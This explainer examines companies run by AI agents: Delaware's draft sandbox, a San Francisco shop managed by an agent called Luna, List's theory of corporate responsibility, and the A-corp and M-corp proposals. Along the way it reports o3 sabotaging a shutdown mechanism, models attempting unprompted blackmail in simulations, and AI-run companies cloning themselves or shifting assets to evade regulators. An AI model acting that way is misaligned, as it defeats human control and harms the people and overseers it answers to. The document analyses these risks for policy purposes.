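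Another supporter, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the idea, said AI agents were already making transactions with no one clearly accountable for mistakes. He cited Morgan Stanley letting AI agents use stock trading platforms. This is a weak example, because a bank or customer that trades through software is already a legal person that others can sue. The argument works better for software whose operators can't be identified, but those operators are also the least likely to apply for a supervised trial.

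Money is another reason. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company could be "a huge benefit." This is the charter competition that worried LoPucki. The trial itself would raise little, since even 10,000 AICs would pay only $10 million a year at the draft's annual tax of $1,000. Making AICs permanent would bring in more. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do that if the tests go well, and she would chair the committee that reports on them.

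Critics have focused on liability and secrecy. The law professor Andrew Baker called the liability shield excessively generous and said nobody had justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Zeberkiewicz compares it to the protection any LLC gives its owners, but a manager of an ordinary LLC who carelessly injures someone is personally liable. An AI manager has no money of its own, so victims would have one fewer person to sue.

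Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that records participants give the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's public records law. The public could look up an AIC's name, owner and purpose, but would have no right to see the testing plan or the reports of what went wrong. Other government agencies could receive those documents, and the committee would have to publish a final report. The exemption weakens the argument that the trial would bring AI businesses into the open.

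The sandbox would do less about copying. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reported two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves, a danger LoPucki had also described. A copy would need its own approval and capital to become an AIC. But if Delaware dissolved an AIC, copies of its software already working for companies elsewhere would remain.

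On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents, including safety assessments and details of the industry's involvement. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Comer cited potential harm and a lack of transparency. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

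As of November 19, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it will need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house to pass. For now, the bill shows what some Delaware officials are willing to consider. No AIC exists, and the version that reaches a vote may differ on the clauses that matter most here.

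### A shop managed by Luna

Software already manages at least one small business without a special statute. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business AI can handle. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and makes the daily operating decisions, according to Quinn. It also hires the employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog.

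Luna can hire people, but it is not their legal employer. Software cannot be a party to an employment contract or a lease, so a person or company has to be the party instead, and an unpaid worker or supplier would have a claim against that person or company. Luna's role resembles that of a manager whom an employer can overrule or dismiss.

The shop is better evidence about management than about ownerless companies. It shows that software can hold a manager's job in a business with human staff and real customers. Judging how well it does the job would require the shop's accounts and a record of how often people stepped in to correct it, for which the manager's blog posts are a poor substitute.

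Read literally, Delaware's draft would not let a shop like this sell to ordinary shoppers in the sandbox. An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty," which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals.

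## Whether a company of software agents can answer for its acts

If Luna's shop treats an employee unfairly, the employee can sue whichever person or company signed the employment contract. That determines who pays but not who deserves the blame, because the software made the decision and the owner may have been careful. Christian List has argued that an AI system could itself be responsible in such a case, as a company can. His theory can also be used to test whether a company made up entirely of software could be responsible.

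### Companies and AI systems as agents

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) starts by comparing companies with AI systems, since both can be agents without being human and both can do serious harm. His definition of an agent leaves open what the agent is made of, so its "hardware" can be biological (a human), electronic (a robot) or social (a company). He even describes group agents as a kind of AI that runs on people and procedures.

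An AI system's attitudes can change without any change in its designers' attitudes, whereas an ordinary company's attitudes supervene on those of its human members, meaning that they can't change unless some member's do. List compares the designers to parents, who help shape their children but don't normally answer for what the children do as adults. He argues that people are responsible for an AI system's actions only so far as they knowingly operated it, authorized its use or designed it. Their combined responsibility may still fall short of the harm.

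Responsibility also requires control. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system has free will if the best explanation of its behavior treats it as an agent that has goals, can choose among several options and controls what it does. On this view, a system that follows a program can have control, though many people would deny it. An agent controls an act only if it would not have acted without the intention to do so, and would have acted with the same intention in similar circumstances.

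An AI manager deciding whether to sign a supply contract may run on deterministic hardware, so that the exact state of its circuits fixes what it does next. But many of those states fit the description "wants a cheap supplier and is considering this one," and some lead to signing while others lead to refusal. If the manager is described only as an agent, by its goals and deliberations, both outcomes are possible. List thinks choice belongs at that level of description, for humans as well as machines.

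List doesn't count a chess program as free, because a simple rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play equally well. But if researchers learned to explain a language model's behavior just as simply from its internal computations, the model would apparently stop counting as free, although nothing in it had changed. List can answer that a good explanation is only evidence of agency and doesn't create it, but then a verdict on any present system is provisional. He also says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and he extends the argument to corporations.

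### Which software makes up the company?

List and Pettit developed their account of supervenience for groups of people. Applying it to a company made up of AI systems is an inference from their theory, and the result depends on how the company uses its software. "Members" here means the agents that make up the group, not the owners.

Suppose a single AI system makes every decision. The company accepts a proposition exactly when the system does, so supervenience holds question by question. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns groups of at least two. There is also little reason to treat the company as an additional agent. List's case for group agents rests on needing the group's beliefs and goals to explain what it does, and here the system's own beliefs and goals explain everything the company does. The company is a legal person that the system acts through, much as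 a person acts through a one-person LLC. But if the owner replaces the system with a different model, the company survives and keeps its debts, though it may have entirely new goals.

If three different AI systems replace the three directors and cast the same votes on the permit, the supplier and the contract, a majority again accepts each condition and a majority again refuses to sign. The theorem doesn't require human voters, so this company faces the same choice of procedures as a human board and can also reach a decision that most of its members reject. That possibility is the strongest case for calling a company of software a group agent.

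Some of the theorem's assumptions are less likely to hold for software. The theorem assumes that each voter is consistent, but as List acknowledges, a language model may give conflicting answers when the same question is worded differently. Systems trained on similar data might also agree more often than people do, which would reduce conflicts between votes but lead to more shared mistakes.

The link to humans is weaker as well. If the company's attitudes depend on those of its AI members, and theirs don't supervene on any human's, then the company's attitudes can change while those of every human involved stay the same. In an ordinary company, that can't happen unless the procedure changes. This inference combines two of List's claims and implies that a software company could leave a larger responsibility gap than a human one.

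The answer is less clear when the members are copies of one model. If the three systems are A, B and C, somebody could start two more copies of A, each with its own vote and the same judgments as the original.

| | Permit valid? | Supplier solvent? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |
| With two more copies of A | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 3–2 |

The company now signs, although no system has changed its judgment. If each running copy is a member, the company has two new members and supervenience still holds. If all the copies of A are one member, the company's attitudes have changed while its members' attitudes stayed the same, so supervenience fails. Either way, whoever can make copies can decide the vote. A human board has rules about who may appoint directors, and a software board would need similar rules about who may make copies.

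In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose identifying agents by their goals, so that copies that reliably pursue the same goals belong to one agent, while copies working on competing tasks are separate agents even if their code is identical. This fits the theory of group agency, which also defines agents by what they believe and pursue. The proposal is hard to apply because outsiders have to infer a system's goals from its behavior, and copies can come and go within minutes.

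Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models care whether copies of them survive. But the wording also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, which could have caused the increase.

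### Could the company have acted otherwise?

The control condition is hard to apply because so many people can alter the software. Suppose a company run by AI ships a dangerous heater. The company's owner could have rewritten the operating agreement, the developer could have trained the model differently, and the hosting provider could have switched the model off.

None of this takes control away from the company. An owner can dismiss a human manager too, but the manager still makes choices. List's test is whose intention made the difference. If the owner has to approve each shipment and would have approved this one whatever the software recommended, the software's intention made no difference. If the owner leaves shipments to the software, its intention determines whether the heater is shipped, though the owner could still be at fault for leaving that decision to it.

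A harder case arises if the provider updates the model overnight to be less cautious and the company ships the heater the next morning. The company's intention still makes the difference to whether the heater ships, even though the update changed that intention. List doesn't require agents to control everything that shaped them, since no human could meet that standard. So the company may satisfy the condition, and the provider may be responsible as a designer. If the provider made the change to get that heater shipped, it would be using the company as a tool.

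By this reasoning, a company is most clearly answerable for its acts when nobody else can alter its software, because it then has the best claim to control them. LoPucki includes much the same feature in his definition of an algorithmic entity, and it would also make the company the hardest to stop.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) rejects the idea that control could pass to the software. It describes AI output as "a composite of layered human intents," because people make decisions at every stage of design and deployment. The only exception would be a system that could rewrite all its objectives independently of anything it inherited from humans.

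These layers help investigators find the people who contributed to a harm, but they don't show that anyone intended it. Arbel and colleagues point out that a model's goals emerge from its training data, several kinds of reward, instructions from the provider and the user, and its surroundings. These inputs can conflict, and no human oversees them all. In one set of simulations they cite, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail without being asked to. Requiring complete independence from inherited human intention is also too strict, since human adults inherit much of what they value from other people.

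### Moral judgment and knowledge

List's other two conditions are moral agency and knowledge. A moral agent can judge whether its options are right or wrong and respond to that judgment. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable," because people can challenge it with reasons instead of just applying pressure. Companies achieve this through means such as ethics committees and compliance departments.

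A skeptic could say that companies respond to reasons only because their human members do. List answers that an organization only needs to have the ability to respond to reasons, however it produces that ability. A company of software is a good test of his answer because it has no human members. Current language models can discuss an objection and revise a plan, but that alone wouldn't make the company a moral agent. If its operating agreement let three morally competent systems vote only on expected profit, their moral judgments wouldn't affect the decision. The company in Piovarchy's example, which isn't allowed to consider environmental reasons, has the same defect.

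List describes two ways to build moral judgment into a system. Programmers can write rules into it, which makes its behavior easier to check in advance, but nobody has reduced morality to a complete set of rules. Or they can train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but makes its behavior harder to check. A company could combine the two by putting firm prohibitions in its operating agreement and leaving other cases to a trained model.

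A company run by one system with a reliable memory might meet the knowledge condition more easily than a human firm whose departments don't share information. A company of short-lived copies might do worse. If one copy read that the heater had failed its safety test and then shut down without recording it, the copy that approved the shipment may have had no way to find out. Delaware's draft would presume that an AI company knows whatever its agent can derive, which could help the victim's lawsuit but wouldn't give the software the information when it decided.

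List also mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box," a recorder that stores data about a system's internal state. The recorder would help investigators reconstruct a decision, but it would satisfy the knowledge condition only if the system could consult the records before acting.

### Do software members need control over their own affairs?

List and Pettit's separate demand for member control is meant to protect people from the groups they belong to. If AI members have no interests of their own to protect, the demand does not apply to them. This too is an inference from the theory.

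Having goals isn't enough to give a system interests. A program may try to avoid shutdown because it can't finish its task otherwise, even if shutdown isn't bad for it. List argues that free will doesn't require consciousness, so a system might control its actions without experiencing anything. He thinks conscious AI could have a claim to stronger moral status, which might revive the demand, but in 2021 he called that possibility "very hypothetical."

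A company would still have a practical reason to leave its AI directors some independence. If one director can rewrite the others' judgments, three votes carry no more information than one. The independence would serve the quality of the company's decisions, and directors who lost it would have no grounds for complaint of their own.

### Blame, payment and deterrence

A software company that met all three of List's conditions would be fit for blame, but its victims might still get nothing if it had no money. A simple program with good insurance could pay for every accident without understanding any of them. Deterrence is separate from both blame and compensation, since a program that only maximizes profit would avoid an expensive violation without judging it wrong.

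A legislature can therefore make companies of software agents pay without first settling whether they are moral agents. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up. One use they suggest is to create a target for sanctions when an AI makes contracts. An anonymous referee whose comments List prints argues that courts judge negligence by whether conduct fell below a reasonable standard, so they might attribute a careless act to an AI system, and liability to whoever deployed it, even if the system could not reason morally.

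List wants more than payment when the stakes are high. He argues that regulators should permit autonomous AI in those settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. Either arrangement might need to be backed by assets, guarantees or insurance. He argues that nobody should escape responsibility on the grounds that "the algorithm did it," and where moral agency is unrealistic he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays even if nobody was at fault.

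An ownerless company would have trouble meeting this demand, because it has no owner to accept liability and a hired representative might have no money. Unless an insurer or guarantor took on the risk, the company itself would have to qualify as a moral agent and hold enough assets. Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" avoids the problem. It requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is much closer to List's transfer of responsibility than Delaware's liability shield is.

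### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues accept that humans should often pay for the harm AI agents cause, but think this will not control the agents well enough. They compare an AI to a store employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only the employer, it would miss the person best placed to prevent the crime. An owner can't check every decision an AI makes without losing most of the benefit of using it.

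One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. The owners must disclose their identities and record any transfer of ownership. They could be liable for harms they could reasonably have prevented. The company is a legal person, but it acts only when an AI presents its secure digital certificate. The AI manager can give subordinate systems limited permissions. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to spend up to $1,000 on supplies but not to sell the company's computers.

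The certificate connects each act to an owner. Under the proposal, the AIs would behave because they need resources. Whatever its goal, an AI needs computing power and usually money, which the A-corp holds. A manager would therefore share authority only with systems that had the same goals, and would avoid violations that could cost the company its assets. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. Over time, the argument goes, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent that responds to fines and damages.

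The article uses twins called Anna and Betty to show why the boundaries matter. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one will not deter them, so the law has to punish both.

The second pair is a problem for the proposal itself. Copies of one model could run separate A-corps without favoring the survival of any one of them. Fining one would then have little effect unless a court could reach the others. Natural selection among companies only partly solves this, because it rewards A-corps that keep their resources, and those will include lawbreakers if breaking the law is profitable and enforcement is weak.

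Arbel and colleagues offer an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties. The simulation supports the claim that models can take a fine into account, but it can't show how thousands of competing companies would behave over several years.

### The M-corp

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose legal personhood for AI systems and regard AI-run companies as a way for AI to obtain similar powers without it. They call a company with no human who answers for it an M-corp. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI.

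Hoel and Aguirre argue, as Markovic describes it, that an M-corp that breaks the law risks a fine or dissolution at worst, while the managers of a human company may also go to prison. They imagine thousands of M-corps that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group challenges the regulators in court, moves assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

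A fine deters less if a company can keep most of its assets out of regulators' reach. For example, suppose an illegal scheme would earn $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of detection. A $60 million fine should deter it, because the expected cost is $12 million. But if regulators can reach only $5 million of the company's assets, the expected cost falls to $1 million and the scheme is worthwhile. Human owners can hide assets too, but they can't copy their managers, and those managers can be jailed.

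Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require every company to have a human whom regulators can identify, who actually controls it and is responsible for its actions. They also propose a national registry linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, and a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another, and how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. LoPucki describes directors with thousands of appointments, which suggests that such posing will be common.

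The A-corp and the M-corp critique both reject a company without humans behind it, but they disagree about the human's role. An A-corp's owner may leave the AIs to run the business, and the law relies on the company's assets to influence the AIs. Hoel and Aguirre want a human who is actually in control. Their approach looks safer while AI copies can move between companies, but it would give up much of the autonomy that makes an AI company attractive. The A-corp would become more convincing if regulators could reliably identify related companies and seize their assets together. Arbel and colleagues hope that controlling access to American markets and computing power will force companies into the system.

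### Liability shields and off-switches

Some critics worry more about the businesses that profit from software than about runaway software. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that robot rights would resemble corporate rights and could protect technology firms from accountability.

A case involving Air Canada's chatbot gives some support to this concern. After the chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the case in arguing that current law traces an AI system's actions back to legal persons, and ultimately to humans. But if a separate company run by AI had dealt with the passenger, there would have been a separate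 legal entity to blame.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. A victim still has to establish that the defendant is liable.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, address a different fear, that legal rights would prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous AI. They reply that this problem is already solved for companies, because governments create corporations and can end their rights by dissolving them.

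Alexander and Simon are right that a company's legal status need not be permanent, but dissolving a company doesn't stop its software, which could continue through a sister company. Dissolution also doesn't create money to pay victims. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a scheme in which a company controlled by AI sets up a second company to carry out an illegal task and then cease to exist, so dissolving the second company would only complete the scheme.
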